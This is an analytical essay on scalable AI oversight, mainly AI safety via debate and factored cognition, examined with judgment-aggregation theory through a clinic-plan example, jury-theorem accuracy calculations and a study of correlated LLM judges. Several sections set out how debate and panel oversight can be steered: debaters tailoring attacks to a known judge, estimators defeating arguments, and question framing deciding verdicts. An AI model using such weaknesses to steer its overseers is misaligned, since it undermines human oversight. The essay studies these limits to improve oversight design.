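The person must also check every aspect of the output, since the system in training may change any unchecked aspect in an undesirable way. In the 2018 proposal, one agent could list the aspects and another could point out what the list omits. Premise-based aggregation can likewise go wrong when the premises omit something that matters. The rule R ↔ (P ∧ Q) is correct only if nothing besides P and Q matters, and a plan that doubled every patient's waiting time could still pass under it.

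*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) still lists amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate as proposed ways to oversee systems more capable than their overseers. The paper itself, like much of the theory since 2023, is about debate.

### Debate and the verifiable tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

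In the example debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, the person judging never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather. Irving and colleagues argue that if each agent makes its strongest point, one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. An agent needs to expose a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments to win, however many the opponent has made.

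Debate and amplification both assume that each question they handle has a tree of sub-questions that supports the correct answer, and that each branch ends in a *leaf*, a sub-question a person can judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One AI system claims that the change works, and another claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. They trace the dispute to a library that the function uses, and then to which version of that library the live system runs. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

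In debate, the AI agents have to find the tree of sub-questions, while in basic amplification people have to think of good ones. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate.

A tree supports the answer at the top only if the sub-answers at each branch imply the answer above them, so verifying the leaves is not enough. In the clinic case, this implication is the connection rule, and a judge who doubts the rule can accept both P and Q without accepting R. The tree therefore needs another leaf for whether the sub-answers are sufficient. If raters vote on that leaf too, Dietrich and List's 2007 theorem applies to the group's answers.

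A branch can also fail because a word changes its meaning between leaves. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlined a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, for a system trained by debate. The case compares debate with a process too large to run, in which simulated human judges rule on every leaf of the full tree. UK AISI warns that even this process could miss an argument that defines a term differently in different subclaims. In the clinic case, a rater might call the plan "fair" because it applies one rule to everyone, while the connection rule requires "fair" to mean that no group of patients ends up badly off. UK AISI also limits the system to AI research questions that don't involve value judgments, which would rule out the clinic plan.

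Some questions require a judge to weigh several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the lines of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

Counting prime numbers is an easy case. One agent states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, so the opponent picks that half, and the agents repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Fairness and respect for wishes can't be added up this way until someone decides how much of one makes up for a loss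 of the other.

The assumption also refers to "a judge", but several judges may disagree about the leaves. Rater 2 can verify a tree for rejecting the clinic plan with the single leaf "the plan overrides patients' wishes", and rater 3 can verify one with the single leaf "the plan is unfair". Most raters can therefore verify a tree for rejecting the plan, but not the same tree, and neither leaf would win a majority vote. The tree for accepting the plan has two leaves, P and Q, and each would win a majority vote, although only rater 1 can verify both.

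### Debate on the clinic table

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) represents a question as a network of "and" and "or" steps. At an "and" step, the debater who denies the claim picks which input to attack, and at an "or" step, the debater who asserts it picks which input to defend. They continue until they reach one of the network's own inputs. The judge checks that input, and its value decides the debate. The judge needs at most one check per layer of the network, plus one for the input. The clinic question has one "and" step, so the judge makes two checks, one to see which premise the opponent attacked and one to see whether that premise holds.

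Their theorem gives each input a single value, but the clinic raters disagree about both premises. The following calculation applies the rules of debate to the clinic table and is not a published result. One agent defends the plan, and its opponent must attack P or Q.

| Opponent's attack | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, whoever judges | Plan stands | Plan stands | Plan falls | Stands, 2 to 1 |
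| Q, whoever judges | Plan stands | Plan falls | Plan stands | Stands, 2 to 1 |
| Whichever premise the judge doubts | Plan stands | Plan falls (on Q) | Plan falls (on P) | Falls, 2 to 1 |

If a panel votes on the leaf that the opponent attacks, the plan survives whichever leaf that is. The opponent will attack a premise that lacks majority support if there is one, so under an "and" rule a claim survives exactly when every premise would win a majority. This is the premise-based result, even though the panel votes on only one premise.

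An opponent that can adapt its attack to each judge wins whenever the judge rejects at least one premise. Under the connection rule, those are exactly the judges who reject R, so the outcome matches conclusion-based aggregation. The verdict therefore depends on whether the opponent must choose its attack before it knows who the judge is.

The difference also affects training. When one judge is drawn at random, the agent defending the plan wins two thirds of its debates against a fixed attack, but only one third against an attack tailored to the judge. If a win earns +1 and a loss earns −1, the same raters would give the agent an average reward of +1/3 for defending the plan in the first case and −1/3 in the second.

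Under an "or" rule, the agent asserting the claim gains from knowing the judge. In the 1986 criminal appeal, a defendant who had to argue one ground before the whole panel would lose 2 to 1. If she could argue the coerced confession to Judge A and the jury selection to Judge B, she would win 2 to 1.

Published versions of debate treat the judge differently. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for biased judging, which is premise-based if those judges rule on a single leaf. UK AISI would use a model to simulate human judgment, which could be "an average or sample of multiple human judges". A majority or average gives one answer on each leaf, so the clinic plan would pass. With a sample, the result depends on whether the debaters can work out which rater the model is imitating before they choose a leaf. A human judge who asks questions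 during the debate could also reveal which premise they doubt.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each read a debate of six speeches about a detective story and then named the culprit. When judges read the whole debate, an opponent doesn't need to know who the judges are. It could raise both objections to the clinic plan in one speech. Rater 2 would then accept one and rater 3 the other, and the plan would lose 2 to 1.

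The theory of debate usually leaves out individual raters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question. To allow for fuzzy judgments, one version makes each answer random and independent of the others. For the clinic raters, this oracle would independently answer "yes" to P and to Q with probability two thirds each.

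A procedure that asked the oracle about each premise once would accept the plan 4/9 of the time. If it asked about each premise many times and took the majority answer, it would almost always accept the plan, but if it did the same with R, it would almost always reject the plan. The mathematical definitions cover only procedures that accept more than two thirds of the time when the right answer is "yes" and less than one third of the time when it is "no", so the guarantee does not apply to a procedure that accepts 4/9 of the time.

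Holland and colleagues work with a protocol from the same 2023 research. One agent states a probability for each step of a computation, and the other may dispute one of them. The verifier then averages many independent answers about that step alone. In the clinic case, the first agent could state 2/3 for each premise, and the average would match whichever figure its opponent disputed. The verifier would not learn from this check that only a third of the raters accept the plan.

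The prover-estimator protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 also relies on probabilities, but it changes who chooses the leaf. A *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims and an *estimator* gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, whereas in earlier protocols the opponent chose which subclaim to challenge. If the estimator gives P and Q a probability of 2/3 each, the panel's votes match both figures, but support for each premise doesn't determine whether most raters accept R.

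The prover's guarantee of success also depends on a *stability* condition, which requires that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly affect the main claim. Suppose an argument needs ten independent premises, each 95 percent likely. The probability that all ten hold is about 60 percent, but it falls to 48 percent if each premise is only 93 percent likely. The estimator can therefore defeat such an argument by slightly lowering many probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because they think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition, which used conditional probabilities. The new condition limits changes in each subclaim's own probability, but one can't tell from these probabilities whether the same raters accept several subclaims.

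### One rater for each part

An organisation can divide work so finely that nobody judges the whole output. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, describes solving hard problems through small contributions from people who "don't know the big picture". In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Ought also ran experiments with human participants.

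Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar example about choosing where to buy a house. There are hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of relevant features, such as safety, walkability and price. She imagines many clones, each of whom checks one feature of one neighbourhood and reports to a clone who judges that neighbourhood as a whole. The clones who judge whole neighbourhoods then compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one neighbourhood is left. Even with 100 cities, 24 neighbourhoods in each and 24 features, this takes 57,600 checks.

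Clones share their owner's tastes, so a clone who calls a street "safe" means what the owner would mean. Different people on a team may apply different standards. Suppose the health service picks two clinic raters at random and asks one whether the plan is fair and the other whether it respects patients' wishes. There are six ways to assign the questions, and the plan passes in three of them, although only one of the three raters finds it acceptable. In one of those three, rater 2 approves the plan's fairness and rater 3 approves its respect for patients' wishes, so the plan passes even though both would reject it as a whole.

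CeSIA lists several properties of a good decomposition, including that people can complete each part without relying on the other parts or the overall task, and that the solutions combine into a coherent answer to the original problem. In the clinic case, the first property undermines the second, because each rater answers their own part sincerely and never sees the objection the other would raise.

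Cotra's tournament could run into a different problem if panels of different people made the comparisons. Suppose three neighbourhoods are left and the majorities form Condorcet's cycle, so that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. One neighbourhood has to sit out the first round, and whichever one does wins. If z sits out, for example, x beats y and then loses to z.

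## Which procedure is right more often when there is a correct answer

Suppose an AI system writes a software change that is acceptable (R) if and only if it fixes a reported bug (P) and breaks nothing else (Q). Three engineers review it and split as the clinic raters did. The premise-based procedure approves the change and the conclusion-based procedure rejects it, but here the change is either acceptable or not, so one of the results is wrong. We can compare the procedures by *truth-tracking*, or how often each gives the correct answer. This comparison makes no sense where raters disagree about values and there is no agreed correct answer.

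### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of raters vote on one yes-or-no question. In 1785 Condorcet assumed that each rater has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is more than one half. He also assumed that the raters' errors are independent, so learning that one rater is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single rater, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, all three members of a panel are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven raters the figure is 92.2 percent.

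The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each rater is right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority vote of eleven about 25 percent.

The independence and competence assumptions are hard to satisfy together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same evidence and learned the same methods. You could restore independence by looking only at cases where these shared influences are the same, such as trials in which a convincing witness lies. But most jurors in those trials are probably wrong, so the competence assumption fails. *Jury Theorems* therefore rejects the idea that a huge panel is infallible, but defends the weaker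 claim that larger panels tend to be more reliable. In AI oversight, a persuasive but false explanation attached to an output could mislead a panel in the same way.

### The Bovens–Rabinowicz model

In *Democracy and Argument*, the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz applied the jury theorem to questions with two premises. Their example was a university that gives tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. Each of n raters is right about each premise with probability p, whether the premise is true or false. A rater's errors on one premise are independent of their errors on the other and of everyone else's errors. Each premise holds with probability q, independently of the other.

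Let M be the probability that a majority is right about one premise, which the jury theorem gives. The third column below gives the probability that the premise-based procedure is right about R. The last column gives the probability that one rater's overall verdict is right, which you need first to calculate how often the conclusion-based procedure is right.

| Situation | How likely it is | Premise-based procedure is right | One rater's overall verdict is right |
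|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both hold | q² | M² | p² |
| Only P holds | q(1 − q) | 1 − M(1 − M) | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Only Q holds | q(1 − q) | 1 − M(1 − M) | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Neither holds | (1 − q)² | 1 − (1 − M)² | 1 − (1 − p)² |

If only P holds, for example, the premise-based procedure goes wrong only when the majority correctly accepts P and mistakenly accepts Q, which happens with probability M(1 − M). The conclusion-based result is the jury formula with p replaced by v, the figure in the last column. For three raters this gives v³ + 3v²(1 − v).

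With three raters and p = 0.7, M is 0.784, and the procedures are right this often:

| Situation | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Exactly one holds | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither holds | 95.3% | 97.7% |

The overall accuracy depends on how often each situation occurs. If q = 0.5, both premises hold a quarter of the time, exactly one holds half the time, and neither holds a quarter of the time. The premise-based procedure is then right with probability 0.25 × 0.6147 + 0.5 × 0.8307 + 0.25 × 0.9533 = 0.807.

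| Chance q that each premise holds | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 0.8 | 69.7% | 63.3% |

The high figures in the top row are less impressive than they look, because only 4 percent of changes are acceptable when q = 0.2. An organisation that rejected every change without reading it would then be right 96 percent of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how often a group is right for the right reasons, meaning it is right about both premises. This happens 61.5 percent of the time under the premise-based procedure, for any value of q. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it requires most raters to each be right about both premises, which happens 48.5 percent of the time. The premise-based procedure can never do worse by this standard, because if most raters are right about both premises, then most are right about P and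 most are right about Q, but the reverse doesn't follow. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalise the model and also favour the premise-based procedure when the reasons have to be right. The reasons matter if developers will use the group's findings on P and Q to repair the software.

### Why wrong reasons can give the right answer

Suppose the change fails to fix the bug but breaks nothing else. Engineer A sees this and rejects it. Engineer B wrongly thinks that the change fixes the bug but breaks another function, so B rejects it too. Engineer C finds no fault. The majority correctly rejects the change. But B and C think it fixes the bug, and A and C think it breaks nothing else, so the premise-based procedure approves a change that doesn't work.

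B's two errors cancel out in B's verdict. This can happen only when R is false, because a rater who makes any mistake about an acceptable change will reject it. At q = 0.5, the conclusion-based procedure is right for the wrong reasons 32.4 percent of the time, compared with 19.3 percent for the premise-based procedure. This difference just outweighs the fact that the conclusion-based procedure is right for the right reasons less often.

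With three raters, the procedures disagree only when the votes split as in the clinic table. Each premise then has two votes for it and one against, and since the raters are equally reliable, the opposing vote cancels one of the others. The odds that the premise holds are therefore q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the odds are 7 to 3, so each premise is 70 percent likely and R, which requires both, is 49 percent likely. Rejecting the change is then slightly more likely to be right. For q = 0.8, each premise is about 90 percent likely and R is 82 percent likely, so approving the change, as the premise-based procedure does, is more likely to be right. When the procedures disagree, the premise-based one is more likely to be right if the odds on each premise exceed 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

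R would be just as likely if the same two engineers accepted both premises, because each premise would still have two votes to one. The conclusion-based procedure would then approve the change instead of rejecting it, even though the evidence would be equally strong.

The size of the majorities affects how likely R is. If all three engineers accept P and two accept Q, P is 93 percent likely and Q is 70 percent likely, so R is 65 percent likely. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, considered a version of the premise-based procedure that accounts for the size of each majority.

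The conclusion-based procedure compares best with the premise-based procedure when there are few raters, competence is low and q is low. With eleven raters instead of three, and p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 as before, the premise-based procedure is right 92.5 percent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 86.1 percent. The premise-based procedure improves because larger panels make few mistakes about each premise. The conclusion-based procedure still often rejects acceptable changes, since each rater accepts one only 49 percent of the time.

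More premises make this worse. List points out in *Collective Wisdom* that a rater who is right about each of k premises with probability r recognises a true conjunction with probability r^k. If that is below one half, a larger panel voting on the conclusion is even less likely to approve an output that meets every requirement. To stay above one half with ten premises, each rater must be right more than 93 percent of the time on each one. If an output must pass every item of a ten-item checklist, three raters who are each 90 percent accurate on every item would pass a flawless output 75 percent of the time under the premise-based procedure and 28 percent under the conclusion-based procedure.

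### Approving bad outputs and rejecting good ones

Overall accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) instead compares decision rules by their false positive rate, the chance of accepting "P and Q" when it is false, and their false negative rate, the chance of rejecting it when it is true. It concludes that the best rule unavoidably depends on how the two rates are weighted.

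In the example with three raters and p = 0.7, a change that fails on exactly one premise is approved 16.9 percent of the time under the premise-based procedure and 11.4 percent under the conclusion-based one. If it fails on both, the figures are 4.7 and 2.3 percent. But the conclusion-based procedure also blocks more acceptable changes, 51.5 percent against 38.5 percent for the premise-based procedure.

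Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open which procedure to use when one kind of error is worse than the other, but their model can be used to answer that question for three raters. At q = 0.8, the premise-based procedure is right more often overall, and when the two procedures disagree, the change is acceptable 82 percent of the time. Approving it, as the premise-based procedure does, is therefore the better choice unless a wrongful approval is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A wrongful approval is probably not that bad if the worst outcome is a misaligned button, but it probably is if the change could expose medical records. In that case the organisation should prefer the conclusion-based result, even though it's wrong more often.

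An organisation could also keep the premise-based procedure and require unanimity on each premise. The panel would then approve only 0.9 percent of changes with one failed premise, but it would approve only 11.8 percent of acceptable changes.

### When one premise is enough

The comparison reverses if a single true premise is enough to make the conclusion true. Suppose a server is secure if either of two safeguards works, so P is "the first safeguard works", Q is "the second safeguard works" and R is "P or Q". The server is insecure only if both safeguards fail, so the earlier calculations apply with "yes" and "no" swapped.

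With three raters and p = 0.7, if neither safeguard works, the premise-based procedure wrongly declares the server secure 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the conclusion-based procedure. A rater who is wrong about just one safeguard will call the server secure, and the conclusion-based procedure adds up these verdicts even when the raters trust different safeguards. If exactly one safeguard works, the premise-based procedure wrongly calls the server insecure more often, 16.9 percent of the time compared with 11.4 percent. A cautious organisation should therefore prefer the conclusion-based procedure when every premise must hold and the premise-based procedure when one is enough.

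Under an "and" rule, the premise-based procedure is never stricter than the conclusion-based one, and under an "or" rule it is never more lenient. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that neither guarantee extends to other kinds of connection rule. Under a rule that mixes "and" with "or", either procedure may be stricter, depending on the votes.

Mixed rules also make the premise-based result depend on how far the organisation breaks down the question. Suppose a software change breaks nothing else if it touches no shared code or if the tests cover all the shared code it touches. One engineer accepts only the first condition, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If they vote on each condition separately, they reject both and conclude that the change might break something. But if they vote directly on whether the change breaks nothing else,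 they conclude 2 to 1 that it doesn't. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure unstable for this reason and leave open how serious the problem is. In amplification and debate, where a question may go through many levels of sub-questions, someone has to decide at which level people will vote.

### One premise each, or both

Raters may be more accurate when they have less to judge. List considers twenty people who are each right about a premise 60 percent of the time. If all twenty vote on both premises, the majority is right about a given premise 75.5 percent of the time. If they split into two groups of ten, each specialising in one premise, and their individual accuracy rises to 70 percent, each group's majority is right 85.0 percent of the time. The chance of getting both premises right rises from 57 percent to 72 percent.

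The gain from specialising doesn't have to be large. Suppose fifty people, each right 60 percent of the time, split evenly between two premises. Each premise then gets half as many votes, but raising individual accuracy above 63.9 percent more than makes up for that. With fifty-two people and four premises, accuracy has to rise above 69.2 percent.

*Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, has the closest formal model of split evaluation. In this model, a rater who judges both premises is right about each with probability p, and a rater who judges only one is right with a higher probability s. The premises are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. Terzopoulou and Endriss recommend a weighted majority vote on each premise, followed by the connection rule. A rater's vote has weight ln(s/(1 − s)) if they judged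 one premise and ln(p/(1 − p)) if they judged both.

In their example, a committee will hire Alice if two of her papers are excellent. One professor, the specialist, has read only the first paper and thinks it is excellent. The other two have read both and think only the second is excellent. If p = 0.7 and s = 0.8, the specialist's vote on the first paper has a weight of 1.39 and the other two votes have a combined weight of 1.69, so the committee doesn't hire Alice. If s = 0.9, the specialist's vote has a weight of 2.20, so the committee hires her.

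Terzopoulou and Endriss say that no rule is more accurate about the conclusion than a premise-based one, but this holds only among rules that decide each premise separately. Their proof multiplies the chances of being right about P and about Q, which is valid only if a group's success on one premise is independent of its success on the other. The conclusion-based procedure doesn't decide the premises at all. With three raters who each judge both premises and are right about each with probability 0.7, it is right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for the premise-based procedure. It can't be used in a fully split evaluation, though, because no rater judges both premises.

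They also work out how best to assign the raters:

- With two raters, each should judge a different premise.
- With three, it's better to have two specialists than to have everyone judge both premises if s is greater than p²(3 − 2p). For p = 0.6, that means an accuracy above 64.8 percent. The third rater then makes no difference, because a specialist's vote always outweighs theirs.
- With four, there should always be some specialists. For p = 0.6, two raters should specialise if s is below about 69 percent, and all four should if it's higher.

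Terzopoulou and Endriss calculated the best assignment for panels of five to fifteen raters over a range of accuracies. It never had more than three raters judging both premises, even when judging both made them only slightly less accurate. This supports dividing the premises among raters if, as the model assumes, people become less accurate when they judge more. Experiments would be needed to show how far that is true of people who review AI outputs.

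Raters may also have reasons to misreport. If they all want the group to be right, honesty is their best strategy under the weighted rule. If they want to agree with the group, honesty is still best as long as they don't know how the others voted, so an organisation that rewards agreement should keep the votes hidden. If they want the group to share their own views on the premises, they have no reason to lie when the organisation assigns the premises. But when raters can choose how many premises to answer, a rater who has judged both can gain by reporting only one, because the rule then gives that answer the extra weight of a specialist's. These results don't cover a rater who cares only about the conclusion, like clinic rater 3, who could block the plan by misreporting her view on patients' wishes.

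### Raters who vote strategically

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that raters vote for what they believe. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, the economists de Clippel and Eliaz (2013) assume instead that every rater wants the correct decision and votes in whatever way makes it most likely. Such a rater may vote against their own impression, because their vote matters only when the others are closely divided, and a close division is evidence about the answer.

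Their main result is that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good under this assumption. Whatever raters can achieve by voting on the conclusion, they can also achieve by voting on the premises. To do so, everyone who would have voted "yes" on R votes "yes" on both P and Q, and everyone who would have voted "no" on R votes "no" on both, so each premise gets as many "yes" votes as R would have. In some cases the raters can do strictly better by using the premise votes in other ways. The result holds for any connection rule and any majority threshold short of unanimity, and it doesn't require the premises to be independent of each other.

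This does not contradict the examples in which the conclusion-based procedure does better, because those examples assume honest votes. Strategic raters could copy the conclusion-based result, but Engineer A, who thinks that the change breaks nothing else, would have to vote that it does. The developers would then receive a false report about Q.

De Clippel and Eliaz also find that the advantage of the premise-based procedure almost always becomes negligible when many raters vote independently. Honest raters with p = 0.65 would almost never approve an acceptable change in a very large conclusion-based vote, because each accepts it only 42 percent of the time. But if everyone who finds exactly one fault still voted to approve a third of the time, knowing that people often see faults that aren't there, an acceptable change would get about 57 percent of the vote, a change with one real fault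 41 percent, and a change with two 27 percent, so a large panel would nearly always be right. Raters would need to know p to choose this strategy, and they would all have to adopt it without any discussion.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

All these results assume that raters' errors are independent, and organisations increasingly use several AI models as judges in the hope that different models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third had a different task with two possible answers. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most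 common answer counted as correct.

On the main dataset, each of the nine models was wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but picking that model in advance would require knowing the correct answers.

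Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to measure how much the models' errors overlap. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes contain as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Some items are hard for all judges, but this accounted for only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset, depending on how finely Kohli sorted the items by difficulty.

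Several obvious remedies failed. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using models from different developers didn't help much either, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined two developers' models. Giving more accurate models more weight, as Terzopoulou and Endriss recommend for raters, raised the panel's score on the main dataset from 72.0 to 72.2 percent.

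Kohli's judges answered single questions, so the study doesn't compare the two procedures directly. But shared errors bring the procedures' results closer together. Suppose that 39 percent of the time something leads all the raters to give the same answer on a premise, and that otherwise their errors are independent. Any two raters then have a correlation of 0.39. The procedures can disagree only when this shared influence is absent on both premises, which happens 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37 percent, of the time. The 6.4-point lead of the premise-based procedure at q = 0.8 would then shrink to about 2.4 points. Adding raters would also help less. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, a very large panel would be right about a single premise only 88 percent of the time.

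Human panels did better in Kohli's study, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This figure is probably too high, because the study defined the correct answer as the one that most people gave and so couldn't detect mistakes that most people share. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and Kohli notes that later ones may make less similar errors. The tasks were also short classifications and preference choices, and the similarity between judges may differ when they review code or long answers.

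## Which procedure to use when raters disagree about values

The software change either worked or it didn't, so we could ask which procedure was right more often. The clinic plan is harder, because people disagree about whether the question "Is the plan fair?" has a correct answer. Cognitivists think moral claims are true or false, and non-cognitivists think they express attitudes. List points out in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that this dispute affects what a group should vote on, since cognitivists may want to put more questions to a vote. He adds that a question can have a true answer and still be a bad one to vote on. Many believers and atheists agree that God either exists or doesn't, but List thinks a group divided over this may do better to leave it off the agenda.

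Bovens and Rabinowicz observe that in some contexts the right decision may be whichever one a legitimate procedure reaches, but they think this view often misdescribes what voters believe. People on the losing side may accept a result and still think the group made a mistake by its own standards. Either way, nobody can check the clinic raters against an answer key, so the choice between procedures has to rest on something besides accuracy.

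### Deciding on the reasons as well as the plan

Pettit's case for the premise-based procedure, as List and Bovens and Rabinowicz report it, comes down to four claims:

1. A group that makes decisions for other people should be able to give reasons for them, as we expect of an individual.
2. The group's reasons and decisions should be consistent with one another.
3. People should be able to contest a decision by questioning the reasons for it.
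4. The reasons should be ones that the group has decided on collectively.

Voting on P and Q and then applying the connection rule satisfies all four. Each of the claims is open to objection, though.

A court or a parliament clearly has a duty to give reasons, but it's less clear that three raters hired by a health service do. The health service makes the decision, so it owes patients the explanation, and it could give one that the raters never voted on. Pettit's side can answer that a bare majority against the plan might have no reasoning behind it.

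Consistency doesn't favour either procedure. A group that votes only on R has made no other judgment that its vote could contradict, so consistency matters only when the group must also state its reasons.

The argument from contestability is stronger. Suppose the premise-based procedure approves the clinic plan, and a patient shows that the plan sends people to clinics they had asked to avoid. If she persuades rater 1 or rater 3, Q loses its majority and the plan is rejected. A vote on R alone would give the developers of a rejected plan no reasons they could contest. But the health service could fix this by publishing each rater's reasons, as judges do in separate opinions, because people can contest reasons that the group has never voted on.

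Collectively decided reasons may be reasons that hardly anyone holds. The official case for the clinic plan would be that it is fair and respects patients' wishes, but only rater 1 believes both. List gives a more extreme example of a legislature deciding whether to protect a natural habitat. A third of the members want to protect it only for scientific reasons, a third only for religious reasons and a third only for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough, but each loses by two to one, so the premise-based procedure leaves the habitat unprotected even though every legislator wants to protect it.

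### Agreeing on a verdict without agreeing why

The habitat example is also the strongest example in favor of the conclusion-based procedure. List calls the view behind this procedure the "minimal liberal account". He takes the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote about judges reaching "incompletely theorized" decisions, in which they agree on a result but leave the deeper justification open. On this view, a group usually doesn't need to decide on its reasons, often can't, and may do harm by trying.

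For a single decision, such as protecting a habitat, legislators don't need to agree on their reasons, because the policy is the same whatever those reasons are. But overseeing AI systems involves many decisions. The health service can learn little from a verdict on one clinic plan about the next, which may fail in a different way. If a developer trains a model on verdicts alone, the reasons the model infers will affect how it handles new cases, and nobody has approved those reasons.

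A vote produces a result without agreement, so a group can decide on its reasons even if disagreement about them never ends. Raters may also disagree just as much about the verdict. On the clinic table, P, Q and R each divide the raters 2 to 1, so voting on R reveals no more agreement than voting on the premises. Disagreement about reasons does support voting on the verdict instead when the verdict has more support than any of the reasons for it, as with the habitat.

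Deciding on reasons may do harm by driving away people who support the decision. An atheist environmentalist might gladly vote to protect a habitat but object to a declaration that the habitat is God's creation. But keeping reasons private also protects bad ones. If a rater rejected the clinic plan because it helps a group of patients he dislikes, a vote on R would count his answer like any other.

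List describes a compromise he finds in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. The group votes only on reasons that people with very different worldviews could share. The clinic raters could vote on whether the plan respects patients' wishes without voting on why wishes matter.

He also shows that the same pattern of votes can call for different procedures. In the habitat example, each person accepts exactly one of three sufficient reasons. The same pattern arises when three judges each think a defendant guilty of a different crime. All three think the defendant should go to prison, but a court has to name the crime, and wrongly imprisoning someone is worse than wrongly freeing them, so List would use the premise-based procedure and let the defendant go. The pattern also arises when three judges each find a different procedural flaw in a trial. In that case, List would give priority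 to the conclusion and order a new trial, again to protect the defendant, though he is less sure of this case.

His reasoning about the courts partly depends on which mistake is worse, and "mistake" suggests a correct answer. Even without a correct answer, a health service can similarly ask whether the plan's supporters or its opponents should have to win a majority for their view as a whole. If the plan would take away a choice of clinic that patients have now, it seems reasonable to require that most raters accept the entire plan, which favours the conclusion-based procedure. If few could defend the present system, the case for that procedure is weaker.

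Letting the raters choose the procedure, as Kornhauser and Sager suggested for courts, may not help much. Bonnefon's *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* reports two experiments in which the same participants saw judgments framed positively and negatively. Changing the frame could reverse their preference between the two procedures, and the final decisions changed with it. A vote on the procedure might therefore depend on whether the ballot describes what makes a plan acceptable or what makes it unacceptable.

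### How the choice of questions decides the verdict

P and Q are the obvious premises for R, but R can be split in other ways. Let S be the proposition that the plan is either both fair and respectful of patients' wishes, or neither. The plan has both qualities exactly when it is fair and S is true, so R is equivalent to "P and S" as well as to "P and Q".

| | P: fair | Q: respects wishes | S: both or neither | R: acceptable |
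|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the health service asks about P and Q, the premise-based procedure approves the plan. If it asks about P and S instead, P passes and S fails, so the procedure rejects the plan, although no rater has changed their mind. The group would also be committed to saying that the plan disregards patients' wishes, because it has found the plan fair and denied that fairness and respect for patients' wishes go together. If the health service asks about Q and S, the group rejects the plan as unfair.

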